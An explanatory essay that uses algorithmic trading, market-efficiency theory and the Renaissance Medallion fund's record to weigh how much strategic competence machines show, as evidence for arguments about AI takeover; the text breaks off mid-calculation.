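# Algorithmic trading and adaptive markets as evidence on machine strategic competence

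## Machine trading and the question it is asked to answer

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides what, when or how to buy and sell. The practice developed on American exchanges in the 1980s, when new technology let firms send orders for many stocks at once instead of carrying notes across the floor by hand. By the middle of that decade, computers could enter the orders themselves. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, describes this history in *Algorithmic Trading* (2023) and reports that programs made 74% of the trades on Dutch venues in November 2020.

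Financial markets are one of the few places where machines have competed for decades, for real money, against people and other machines that change their behaviour in response. The economist Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis holds that the efficiency of markets varies as traders compete, learn, enter and fail. The trading record may be evidence about strategic competence, meaning the ability to choose and revise plans that reach a goal against opponents who respond. Many arguments that AI systems could take control away from humanity assume that machines will have a great deal of this competence.

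### Orders, funds and returns

A market order buys or sells immediately at roughly the current price, while a limit order trades only at a stated price or better, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *Types of Orders*. The exchange keeps waiting limit orders in a list called the order book. Most exchanges fill the best-priced order first and, when prices are equal, the earliest one, as the trading firm Optiver explains in *Orders and the order book*. Optiver is a market maker, which means it offers to both buy and sell the same asset. If it offers to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02, it earns two cents when it has done both, provided the price does not move against it between the two trades.

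A hedge fund is a private investment fund, open mainly to institutions and wealthy people, with fewer legal limits than an ordinary mutual fund. It can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. The SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* gives the example of an investor who sells borrowed shares at $60 and buys them back at $40, making $20 a share before costs. If the price rises to $80 instead, the investor loses $20 a share, and the potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. A hedge fund can also use leverage, which means borrowing to take positions larger than its own capital. If its positions are three times its capital, it loses 12% of its capital when they fall 4%. A market-neutral fund balances bought and short-sold positions so that moves of the whole market roughly cancel out. It makes money if the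 stocks it bought do better than the ones it sold short, whether the market rises or falls.

Suppose a fund returns 12% in a year when the stock market returned 10% and safe government bills paid 2%. Suppose too that the fund tends to move three-quarters as much as the market, so that its market exposure, or beta, is 0.75. Anyone could have had the 2% from bills. Carrying three-quarters of the market's risk paid another 0.75 × (10% − 2%) = 6%. What remains is alpha:

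12% = 2% (bills) + 6% (market exposure) + 4% (alpha)

Only the 4% might reflect skill, and it shrinks if the fund had another well-known tilt, such as toward cheap companies, that happened to do well that year. Hedge funds also typically charge 1–2% of assets a year plus 15–20% of profits, according to the SEC's *Hedge Funds*. At the top of both ranges, the manager takes 2% and then a fifth of the remaining 10%, leaving the investor with 8%, the same return as a mix of three-quarters index fund and one-quarter bills. The fund's alpha all went to fees, so a claim about a fund's record means little until one knows whether the figure is before or after fees.

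Alpha also doesn't reflect how much returns vary. The Sharpe ratio accounts for this by dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of returns. If the fund's average return is 12% a year, its volatility is 20% and the risk-free rate is 2%, its Sharpe ratio is (12 − 2)/20 = 0.5.

Researchers without a fund use a backtest, a simulation of a trading strategy on past data. Backtests make strategies look better than they are in at least two ways. The simulation can use information from after the simulated date, which is called look-ahead bias, and the traders in the past data don't react to the simulated trades.

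### The kinds of machine trader

The legal definition of algorithmic trading covers very different activities. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, trading is algorithmic when a program sets some parameter of an order (whether to send it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it afterwards) with limited or no human intervention, according to the law firm Macfarlanes's summary in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

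An execution program carries out a trading decision that somebody has already made. For example, a pension fund may want to sell a million shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the program splits the order and sells the pieces through the day. Much of the reported growth in algorithmic trading is of this kind. Cocksedge reports in *Beyond the Data* that about 63% of the hedge funds answering a 2025 trade-press survey relied on algorithms for more than half of the value they traded. That figure describes how funds execute their trades, so it is not evidence that machines choose investments well.

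A quantitative fund is an investment fund that chooses its positions using statistical models rather than case-by-case human judgment. The models typically rank a large number of stocks by predicted return, and the fund buys from the top of the list and often sells short from the bottom, holding each position for days, weeks or months. People still choose the data, build and replace the models, and decide how much to borrow. Any competence the fund shows therefore comes from both the models and the staff, and it can be hard to tell how much each contributes.

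High-frequency traders compete on speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*, they try to earn a small amount on each of many trades, by market making or by exploiting differences in a stock's price between two venues. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, gives a simplified description of a program that several such firms use. A machine-learning model computes a theoretical price from the state of the order book over the last few milliseconds, and a short rule buys if the market price is lower. The regulator's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that 80% to 100% of the algorithms that four major Dutch firms used for liquid, standardised instruments relied on machine learning. But nearly all the sophistication is in predicting the price. The program chooses from only a few actions and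 does little that could be called planning.

The newest machine traders are LLM trading agents, programs that prompt a large language model to decide what to trade and then carry out its decision. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a common design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores experience, reasons about a decision, trades, and learns from the outcome. Older quantitative models predict a price or return without explicit reasoning. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) separates trader agents, which issue buy, hold or sell decisions, from "alpha miners", which search text and numbers for predictive signals. LLM trading agents look more like the general-purpose planners in takeover arguments than any other machines in the market do, but they also have by far the shortest record.

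It is unclear how much real money AI agents handle. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, wrote in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that few firms let AI agents trade entirely on their own, and that people usually still design the approvals the agents must pass. Three months later, Chmiel (2026) reported in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* that at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to live client accounts. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, counted 836 uses of AI of all kinds in *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). Of these, 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading, and 5% ran with the human "out of the loop". The mix of firms surveyed helps explain why so few uses were in trading when the AFM found that machine learning was nearly universal. A third of the firms had ten employees or fewer, and only 8 firms were in the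 Netherlands, compared with 184 in Portugal and 135 in Malta. The survey probably represents ordinary European investment firms well but specialist trading houses poorly.

### How a market differs from chess or Go

The best-known machine victories over people came in board games. The program AlphaZero, starting from random play and knowing only the rules, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, as its makers reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It learned by playing against itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that self-play can supply the training data only where there is a perfect model or a precise set of rules.

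A market has precise rules for matching orders, but no rules determine what happens next. A program that trades against copies of itself in a simulator learns how to beat those copies in that simulator. Even the matching rules can change. The AFM recounts that after the crash of 1987, the New York Stock Exchange banned the use of its automated order system for arbitrage trades for several weeks and introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices collapse.

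Chess and Go are also two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a good enough strategy works against any opponent, and AlphaZero can play well without information about its opponent. Traders have no such strategy to find. Alpha usually comes from other people's mistakes or their need to trade in a hurry, and the income disappears when those people learn, leave or go bankrupt. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so AlphaZero would also do badly if its game changed. A trading model can face a change about as large without warning.

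Nonstationarity is the general term for change over time in the statistical patterns a model has learned. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits a forecast's error into three parts, due to a model too simple for the truth, too little data, and data from conditions that no longer hold. A more complex model reduces the error from simplicity but needs more data to fit, and in finance more data usually means older data. So a simple model fitted to a short recent period can beat a complex one fitted to the whole history, especially when conditions are most volatile.

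Their own procedure chooses the model and the length of history together, and they tested it on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. In the 1990 recession it still forecast slightly better than a constant guess of zero, while models fitted to medium or long histories did worse. Over the whole period, its squared error was about 5% lower than that of guessing zero (an R² of 0.049). The strategy built on its forecasts had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33, against 0.30 for the best rival with a fixed window, or very roughly 1.1 against 1.0 when annualized. These results come from a backtest, and they show what a 14% improvement in forecasting amounts to in this field. A rival line of research, which Capponi and colleagues discuss, holds that forecasts keep improving as models grow. Its theory assumes stable patterns, and two of its main proponents, Kelly and Malamud, name nonstationarity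 as an open problem.

Recessions and changes in government policy cause some of this drift, but traders cause a good deal of it themselves. In *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different*, the quantitative investment firm AQR explains that people who can reliably predict a rise in price will buy, and their buying lifts the price until little of the predicted rise remains. By contrast, a program that learns to recognise cats does not change what cats look like. *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (2021) concludes that the weak signal in market data results from competition and is not a fixed property of the data. Opportunities to profit from such predictions are becoming "ever more fleeting" as the computers that exploit them improve, according to *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026), although some very fast systems still profit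 from them.

A trading program's orders help set today's price, which becomes part of the history it uses tomorrow. Its inputs and forecasts can therefore change even while its code and weights stay fixed. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models a whole market of such programs. The AFM found a crude real case in which a high-frequency market maker's algorithm detected the arrival of its own order, treated it as new information and cancelled its orders. The cancellation triggered a new order, and the cycle repeated.

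A Go program gets a clear result at the end of each game, but a year of returns gives a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 little evidence of whether its strategy works. Its average excess return would take (2/0.5)², or 16, years to stand two standard errors above zero, and by then the market in which it earned the early returns may be gone. High-frequency traders get useful feedback much sooner, since thousands of trades a day can show within days whether a rule works. This difference alone is reason to expect different kinds of machine trader to have different records.

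### Two readings of the record

Takeover arguments usually start their discussion of strategic competence from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom lists "strategizing" among six abilities that might let an AI take control of the world. Katja Grace's reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* gives its purpose as "achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition". Bostrom counts such an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Markets offer a rough, small-scale version of that test, because a trader who beats the market has done better than prices set by everyone else's combined money and judgment. They also bear on an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, because trading firms have been buying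 more computing power and talent for decades and some of their returns are on record.

On one reading of that record, machines already win an open contest. They have no complete set of rules, and their opponents are clever, well funded and free to change methods. Programs have still taken over most of the trading, and some of the firms that run them have grown rich. If that reading is right, the comforting belief that machines excel only in closed worlds like Go was out of date before anyone had built a capable language model.

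On the other reading, even the best machines have only small, temporary edges. Their forecasts are barely better than chance, the patterns they exploit fade once others find them, and a strategy can manage only so much money before its own trading removes the profit. People repair the machines throughout and occasionally switch them off. If a great deal of intelligence achieves no more than this against opponents who adapt, then the prediction that an AI will outplan all of humanity needs further argument.

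The headline facts are consistent with trading programs being either good or poor strategists. Programs might make 74% of trades because they are good at strategy or because they do routine work cheaply. A thin edge might mean that a program is weak, or that it is strong but now competes with other strong programs, just as evenly matched chess grandmasters mostly draw despite playing well. Distinguishing these explanations requires more specific evidence about how much alpha remains after fees, on how much money and for how long, and whether the program or its staff found a new way to win once the opponents had changed.

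## Theory: how large an edge any trader can keep

The efficient markets hypothesis holds that the price of a security reflects all available information. If analysts could reduce everything known about a company to a forecast of the cash it will pay its owners each year, the correct price would be the value of those payments today, discounted for waiting and for risk. The hypothesis is that the market as a whole arrives at this price even though many individual traders get it wrong. Laurence Siegel describes it this way in Advisor Perspectives' *What We Can Learn from Andrew Lo's Adaptive Markets* (2017), a review of Lo's book. It follows that nobody can beat the market, after allowing for risk, except by luck, so even a brilliant trading program would have an expected alpha of zero.

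A single lasting opportunity for abnormal profit would refute the efficient-market hypothesis, and Siegel writes that there are so many examples that nobody considers the hypothesis literally true. Proving that a profit is abnormal is hard, though, because one first needs to know what return the risk alone should have earned. Prices can be slightly wrong or very wrong, and other theories try to explain how wrong they can stay and who profits from the errors.

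### Why some mispricing has to survive

Research costs money. If prices already held all information, a firm that paid analysts could get the same information free from the price, so it would let the analysts go. Once every firm had done this, nothing would put new information into prices, and the first firm to hire an analyst again would make easy profits, so neither situation can last. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) concludes that prices must stay wrong by just enough for the profits from research to cover its cost, an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

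In their model, a risky asset pays θ + ε. Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ, while nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price. A high price may mean that informed traders have seen good news, or only that few shares happen to be for sale, and the uninformed can't tell which. Economists call this confusion noise, and it is what lets informed traders earn back their costs. As more traders pay for θ, their orders tie the price more closely to it. The uninformed then learn more from the price, and the advantage of paying shrinks. Traders stop switching when both groups are equally well off. At that point, the share of the information that the price fails to reveal is

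1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and c is the cost of research. The variance of θ divided by the variance of ε is n, which is large when traders can use research to predict most of what will happen. If n is 1 and ac is 0.02, the price leaves about 4% of the information unrevealed. Halving c reduces this to about 2%. More noise makes the price less informative, but it also makes information more valuable, so more traders buy it. These two effects cancel exactly, so the amount of noise does not appear in the formula.

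Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove their conjectures in general. They worked them out for one convenient case, with normally distributed returns and a particular attitude to risk. Their finding that cheaper research leaves less mispricing is therefore more reliable than their exact figures. Computers have made many kinds of research much cheaper.

As a simpler example, suppose that the mispricing traders know how to exploit in some market is worth $100 million a year, and that research teams costing $5 million a year each share it equally. With 10 teams, each takes in $10 million and makes a profit of $5 million, so more teams enter. With 20 teams, each takes in $5 million and only breaks even, even if all of them are brilliant. A 21st team would cut each team's takings to $4.76 million, less than its costs, and one would have to quit.

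Now one of the 20 teams finds a way to do the same work for $2 million. It still takes in $5 million, so it makes a profit of $3 million a year. If every rival copies the method, new teams enter until 50 share the $100 million, and profits return to zero even though every team is more efficient than any was at the start.

Profit in this example measures a team's advantage over its rivals, not its absolute ability. But the example fixes the $100 million artificially. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, mispricing shrinks as informed traders enter, and a team that could find mispricing invisible to everyone else would have that additional profit to itself. The size of that profit is an empirical question that the theory leaves open.

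### Who takes the other side

When a better-informed trader buys a share that is about to rise, somebody else has agreed to sell it. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions nobody would agree to such a trade, whatever the traders had privately learned. Their no-trade theorem assumes that traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret any given piece of news, and have already made every trade that would benefit both sides for ordinary reasons, such as insurance. It must also be common knowledge that both sides find any new trade acceptable, meaning that each knows this, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Once the traders receive private information, their only remaining motive for trading is to win a bet, and each side would take the other's willingness to bet as a reason to refuse.

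Their example is a one-dollar bet on an event whose odds depend on a hidden number from 1 to 5, in this case 3. The first trader learns only that the number is 3 or 4, the second only that it is 2 or 3, and each calculates a two-thirds chance of winning. Naive traders would both accept. A more careful first trader asks what the second would have done if the number had been 4. The second would then know only that it was 4 or 5. The first trader would refuse the bet at 5, so the bet could go ahead only at 4, where the second would probably lose. The second would therefore refuse. So if the second trader accepts, the number must be 3, where the odds are even, and anyone who dislikes risk turns down an even bet. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

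Milgrom and Stokey concluded that a trader with new information is never "small" relative to the market, because any attempt to profit from the information puts it into the price. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that their theorem assumes away the process by which prices form, since every trader in it can already calculate the equilibrium price. The objection seems right, and people do trade in enormous volumes, some because they need cash or want to hedge a risk, and others because they overrate what they know. An informed trader can earn money only where the theorem's assumptions fail, and only for as long as they do, so the theorem is most useful as a guide to where profits come from.

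Arithmetic also limits traders' edges, regardless of what anyone knows. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) defines a passive investor as one who holds every security in proportion to its share of the market, and calls everyone else active. If the market returns 10%, passive investors get 10% before costs. The market's return is the average of the two groups' returns, weighted by money, so active investors must also average 10% before costs. They spend more on research and trading, so they average less than passive investors after costs. If one trader with 5% of the active money beats the market by 4 percentage points before costs, the other 95% must trail it by an average of about 0.2 points.

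Sharpe adds that the winners must manage a minority of the active money. The arithmetic doesn't strictly require this, since 90% of the money could beat the market by 0.1 points if the other 10% trailed it by 0.9. It does require somebody to lose, so professional funds can beat the market as a group only if individual investors or other outsiders trail it.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, challenges the equality itself. Even passive investors have to trade regularly, because companies issue and buy back shares and index providers change their lists. Active investors as a group can profit from trading with them. This adds passive investors to the pool of possible losers, which helps explain how a whole industry of trading firms could be profitable at once.

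### Why a skilled manager's investors may gain nothing

Most skilled traders manage other people's money. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) explains why those people may not benefit from that skill. In Berk and Green's model, nobody knows at first how good a manager is, so investors judge managers by past returns and move money to those who have done well. Larger funds are harder to run, because big orders push prices against the fund and good ideas run out. Money keeps arriving until investors expect to earn no more than they would from a passive investment with the same risk.

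Suppose a manager's first dollar should earn 6.5% a year more than the benchmark, and the manager charges a 1.5% fee. Actively managing $1 billion costs $10 million a year in trading, and this cost rises with the square of the amount. The manager does best by actively investing $3.25 billion, which earns $211 million above the benchmark before trading costs and about $106 million after them. In the model, the fund grows to about $7 billion, and the manager holds the extra money in the index. The 1.5% fee on the whole fund comes to the same $106 million, so the investors get the benchmark return. If the manager were twice as skilled, the fund would grow to $28 billion and the fees to about $420 million, and the investors would still get the benchmark return.

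Berk and Green showed that good fund returns can fail to persist even when managers are skilled, because investors move their money to skilled managers. Researchers had often taken this lack of persistence as a sign that the returns were luck. Berk and Green then chose values for skill that roughly matched how often real mutual funds close and how money flows between them. With those values, the average manager earns 6.5% above the benchmark on the first dollar, and about 80% of managers can beat their own fees on at least that dollar. These figures depend on investors being rational. If investors give money to managers too readily, the figures overstate skill.

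A manager in the example above who owned $3.25 billion and took no outside money would keep the whole $106 million, or 3.25% a year above the benchmark. So a fund closed to outsiders can beat the benchmark by a wide margin year after year while an open fund with equal skill only matches it. Dollar gains are therefore a better guide to skill here than percentage returns. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, describing Berk's later research, cites the mutual fund manager Peter Lynch, who extracted less than $1 million a month from markets in his first five years and over $20 million a month in his last.

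The details of the model are in dispute. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles cases where investment returns push a fund away from its best size, and offers an alternative. Gârleanu and Pedersen (2016), in *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management*, assume that finding a good manager takes effort. In their model, informed managers beat the market after fees, since otherwise nobody would search for them. Some of the excess return can therefore reach investors, but mainly large and sophisticated ones.

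### Markets as ecosystems

Apart from the arithmetic, these theories mostly assume that people draw correct conclusions from what they see. Lo (2004), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, assumes instead that people use rules of thumb, change them by trial and error, and sometimes fail before they have learned. Behaviour that looks irrational may be a habit that worked well somewhere else. How much information prices reflect then depends on conditions at the time and the mix of market participants, whom Lo compares to species.

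Survival matters more than profit in this account, and a simulation by Lo and Thomas Brennan shows how the choice with the best odds can lead to extinction. Simulated animals live either in a valley, where their young survive sunshine but drown in rain, or on a mountain, where the reverse is true. It is sunny 75% of the time, so the valley is the best choice for any one animal. The population that lived entirely in the valley grew fastest until the 14th generation, when it rained and they all died. After 25 generations, the largest population was one that had kept a quarter of its members on the mountain. A trader with the best average forecast can likewise be wiped out by betting everything on it.

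Lo (2012), in *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order*, draws the more specific implication that market efficiency should be a matter of degree. New markets should usually be less efficient than old ones, and efficiency can fall again when conditions or participants change. The reward for taking risk should also vary, and may even turn negative when frightened investors sell. Alpha should shrink as others adopt a strategy, either to zero or to a level at which the remaining risk deters newcomers. It may reappear a few years later, after enough people have given up the strategy. This reappearance is the most distinctive of these claims, because under the efficient markets hypothesis there would be no alpha to lose or recover.

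As evidence about risk, Lo reports a correlation of −59.9% between the volatility and the return of US stocks over rolling five-year periods from 1930 to 2010. The sample is small, because those 81 years contain only about 16 separate five-year periods. An older explanation for the correlation is that a fall in share prices leaves indebted companies more heavily in debt, which makes their shares more volatile. Lo replies that the effect is even stronger among companies with no debt.

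In a review in Advisor Perspectives, Siegel objects that none of this amounts to a hypothesis. A hypothesis should predict a result and give a mechanism, and Siegel finds only general observations about life. Siegel extracts just one prediction, that some prices are more efficient than others, so ancient Greek vases should offer more chances of profit than Treasury bonds. Lo had already conceded part of this. In the 2004 paper, Lo admits the "qualitative nature" of the idea while claiming "surprisingly concrete implications", and in the 2012 paper describes it as less developed than its rival but improving as data accumulate. That reply is only partly convincing. The claim that alpha comes back would be testable if someone said beforehand how soon it would do so, and after how many traders had left. Without those numbers, almost any pattern of decline and recovery fits the claim.

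Models of market ecology supply some of the missing mechanism. J. Doyne Farmer's *Market Force, Ecology and Evolution* (2002) models a market in which net buying raises the price by an amount that depends on the market's liquidity. Traders follow fixed strategies, such as buying whatever looks cheap or whatever has recently risen, and reinvest their profits. The money behind each strategy then follows the same kind of equation that biologists use for populations of competing species. Farmer roughly estimated that a market takes years to decades to become efficient.

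Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2021), simulated a market of value investors, trend followers and traders who buy and sell at random. Each strategy's average return depended strongly on how much money followed each of the three. Without chance, the market would have drifted slowly toward efficiency. With returns as noisy as real ones, luck kept moving money into the wrong strategies, and the market spent long periods away from efficiency. Because the simulated traders never invent new strategies, the simulation shows how competition changes a strategy's value but not how a capable opponent would revise its strategy.

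### What the record of a far better trader would look like

Suppose one trader, human or machine, is much more capable than all the others. Under a strict efficient markets hypothesis, that ability earns nothing, so a long record of alpha would count against the hypothesis. Under the other theories, the trader can profit, but only within limits, the first of which comes from the trader's own orders.

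In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders whose information is nearly perfect respond to it so strongly that the price reveals it. The share of traders who pay for information falls toward zero, and so does the amount of trade. But the traders in that model ignore their own effect on prices, which a dominant trader would not do. Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) models a single trader who knows an asset's true value and allows for this effect. Market makers receive this trader's orders mixed with uninformed orders from people trading for unrelated reasons. In one round of trading, the trader does best by limiting the order so that the price reveals only half of what the trader knows. The expected profit is half the standard deviation of the asset's value multiplied by the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. If those are $2 a share and 100,000 shares,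 the profit is $100,000. The trader already knows the true value, so greater intelligence would not raise this profit. It would be larger only in a market with more uninformed trading or more uncertainty about value.

By Sharpe's arithmetic, as a trader's share of the active money grows, other active investors must lose more for it to keep the same edge. A trader with 5% of that money could beat the market by 10 points a year while the others trailed by about half a point. If it held half, the others would have to trail by 10 points every year, and they would presumably buy index funds long before that. If it held all of the active money, it would earn the market return before costs.

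A reputation for skill would also hurt the trader. By Milgrom and Stokey's reasoning, anyone who recognised its orders and had no pressing need to trade would refuse them, so it would probably hide its orders and explain very little. If it accepted outside money, Berk and Green's model implies that the public would see a huge fund with ordinary returns after fees. If it refused outside money, the public might see very high percentage returns on a limited sum. Modest returns are therefore weak evidence of modest ability. Large dollar profits sustained for many years would be much stronger evidence of superiority, though only over the rivals of the time.

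Under Lo's hypothesis and the ecological models, a trader this good would also use up its own opportunities as its victims learned or left. Farmer found that traders who maximise profit slow the market's progress toward efficiency, because they don't trade on a pattern so heavily that it disappears. This restraint could make one strategy last longer, but the trader would still need new ones as conditions changed. Repeatedly replacing failing strategies with ones that worked would be better evidence of strategic competence than making the same profits from a single strategy that nobody else happened to discover.

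## Track records of quantitative and AI-run funds

In theory, a trader far better than its rivals could earn very high percentage returns for decades, as long as it refused outside money and kept the sum it traded small. Renaissance Technologies, a New York firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, has a record like this with its Medallion fund, which started in 1988 and trades on statistical models. The fund's yearly results from 1988 to 2018, published in Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), average 66% before fees and 39% after fees.

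### Medallion

Medallion started with $20 million and held about $5 billion by 2002. From 2010 to 2018 the firm kept it at roughly $10 billion and paid out the profits. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, reprint Zuckerman's figures year by year. The fund broke even in 1989 and made a trading profit in each of the other 30 years. Its best year was 2008, during the financial crisis, when it returned 152% before fees. Profits totaled about $104 billion, including $64 billion in the last nine years.

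Medallion charges unusually high fees, which Institutional Investor reports as 4% of assets plus 36% to 44% of profits. At the 36% rate, a 66% gain shrinks to about 40%. But the fund closed to outside investors in 2005, and since then the fees have been paid largely by the firm's own employees, so the return before fees is the better measure of how well the fund trades.

Some accounts overstate the fund's record. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated in a 2020 paper that $100 left in the fund for 31 years would have grown to $398.7 million, a figure that the investment blog The 7 Circles repeats. Guo and Liu point out that, by the same reasoning, the original $20 million would have become $78 trillion. Nobody could have earned this, because the firm paid out profits instead of letting them accumulate in the fund. Guo and Liu instead add up the profits that the starting capital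 earned, and get a compound return of 31.8% a year before fees. This figure understates the fund's skill, because it assumes that profits earned nothing after they were paid out. In their own example, a fund capped at $100 that makes $50 every year for ten years has a compound return of only 19.6% a year, although it earns 50% on its capital every year. Each year's return and the dollar profit are more useful here.

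Market risk doesn't explain Medallion's returns. Cornell found that the fund's beta was negative, so it tended to gain slightly when the market fell. The returns were also steady for their size, with a standard deviation of about 32% and a Sharpe ratio of about 2 before fees, assuming government bills paid 3% on average. At that ratio, one year of returns is about as strong evidence of skill as 16 years at a ratio of 0.5.

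In a career of reading papers on investment performance, Cornell had "never seen anything like" Medallion's record, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. A record this good invites suspicion of fraud. By Simons's own account, quoted in Fortune (2024), the SEC studied Renaissance after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008 and found nothing. A better reason to believe the figures is that Medallion takes no money from outsiders and has paid out many times its capital, whereas Madoff needed new investors' deposits to pay the old ones. Guo and Liu also checked the record against Simons's fortune of about $26 billion in 2020, including gifts to charity, and found that it fits growth of 25.6% a year since 1988. That check is weak because they had to guess Simons's original stake, and published estimates of the fortune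 may rest on reports of the same returns.

### The funds for outsiders

Renaissance launched its Institutional Equities fund for outside investors in 2005 and its Institutional Diversified Alpha fund in 2012, and both have performed very differently from Medallion.

| Year | Medallion | Institutional Equities | Diversified Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | +82.4% | −16% | not yet open |
| 2020 | +76% | −22.6% (to 25 December) | −33.6% (to 25 December) |
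| 2024 | +30% | +22.7% | +15.6% |
| 2025 | not public | +2.3% (to November) | −10.3% (to October) |
| 2026 | not public | +12.3% (to October) | +22.4% (to October) |

The 2008 and 2020 figures come from Institutional Investor, which got Medallion's 2020 return from one of the fund's investors. The table shows Medallion's 2008 return after fees. The 2024 figures come from the trade publication Hedgeweek, which took Medallion's return from a post by Zuckerman.

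All of Renaissance's outside funds had their worst year in 2020, and investors then withdrew a net $10.1 billion in five months, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Renaissance Suffers 11 Billion Exodus Meager Quant Returns* (2021). The Institutional Equities fund shrank from nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020 to just under $20 billion in late 2025. It lost 14.4% in October 2025 and gained 12.65% in November, according to Taub's *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (2025). Both funds lost about 4% in the first days of 2026, but they recovered and made money in October, when most of the industry lost money, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

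From 2005 to 2020 the Institutional Equities fund returned 8.05% a year, compared with 9.6% for the S&P 500. This comparison is a little unfair because the fund aims for a beta of 0.4 or less. If its beta was 0.4 and Treasury bills paid about 1% a year, bills and market exposure together account for about 4.4 percentage points of its annual return, leaving an alpha of about 3.6 points. The return may well reflect some skill, but the fund also fell almost 36% between 2007 and 2009.

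### Capacity and the gap between the funds

The Medallion investor who spoke to Institutional Investor said that Medallion and the Institutional Equities fund use the same software and have the same senior managers. A large difference in ability is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the funds. The most likely explanation is capacity, the amount of money a strategy can manage before its own trading eliminates its profit.

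Market impact, the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price, limits a fund's capacity. Suppose a model finds shares that will rise by an average of 1.5 basis points (hundredths of one percent) over the next hour, and every $1 million the fund buys raises the average price it pays by 0.5 basis points. On $1 million, the fund gains $150 and loses $50 to market impact, for a profit of $100. On $1.5 million it makes $112.50, the most it can make. On $2 million the profit falls back to $100, and on $3 million it is zero, even though the forecast is equally good in every case.

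A fund that expects a share to rise 3% over six months can buy slowly for weeks, so it can invest far more money than one that trades quickly. The Institutional Equities fund holds its positions for six months to a year, much longer than Medallion does. But a slower fund makes fewer separate bets, which gives its models less data for detecting that conditions have changed. Size causes some trouble even at that pace, and Renaissance warns investors that large positions held by its outside funds "can be difficult to exit quickly without affecting their prices".

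The cap on Medallion is good evidence for this explanation, because the people who limit the fund's size are the ones who profit from it. If another $10 billion could have earned 70% a year, they would presumably have left it in. The yearly returns are less clear evidence. They averaged 81% from 2002 to 2009 and 72% from 2010 to 2018, when the fund was nearly twice as large, but the earlier average was only 60% without the exceptional years of 2007 and 2008. Perhaps the models improved or trading became cheaper. Renaissance doesn't publish its trading costs, so outsiders can't tell how close the fund is to its limit.

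Leverage alone can't explain the gap between Medallion and the Institutional Equities fund. Medallion borrows more than the outside fund, whose long-term average positions are about 2.5 times its capital, but borrowing can't turn a 22.6% loss into a 76% gain. The outside fund also couldn't have matched Medallion over the long run by borrowing more, because at three times the leverage, its losses between 2007 and 2009 would have wiped it out.

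The different holding periods probably explain much of what happened in 2020. The pandemic and the stimulus payments that followed moved share prices in ways without precedent in the models' data. "There is nothing wrong with the models. It's just the world is wrong," the Medallion investor said of the outside fund. Medallion had huge swings that March too, but it could replace its positions sooner and adapted to the recovery. This is a limited kind of adaptation, because a fund that holds shares for a short time will follow changed conditions fairly quickly even if nobody, human or machine, works out a new plan.

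Renaissance may also keep its best ideas for Medallion and use the rest in the funds it sells to outsiders. That would make sense if the best ideas work only with small amounts of money, so this explanation is hard to separate from the main one. Either way, the same organisation, with the same body of research, averaged 39% a year after fees in one fund and 8% in another. As in Berk and Green's model, the percentage return alone is a poor guide to competence.

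### How small edges add up

Medallion's forecasts can be barely better than guesses. Zuckerman's book attributes to Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, the remark that the firm is right 50.75% of the time. Suppose a trader bets $1 at even stakes and wins with that probability. The average profit is

0.5075 × $1 − 0.4925 × $1 = $0.015

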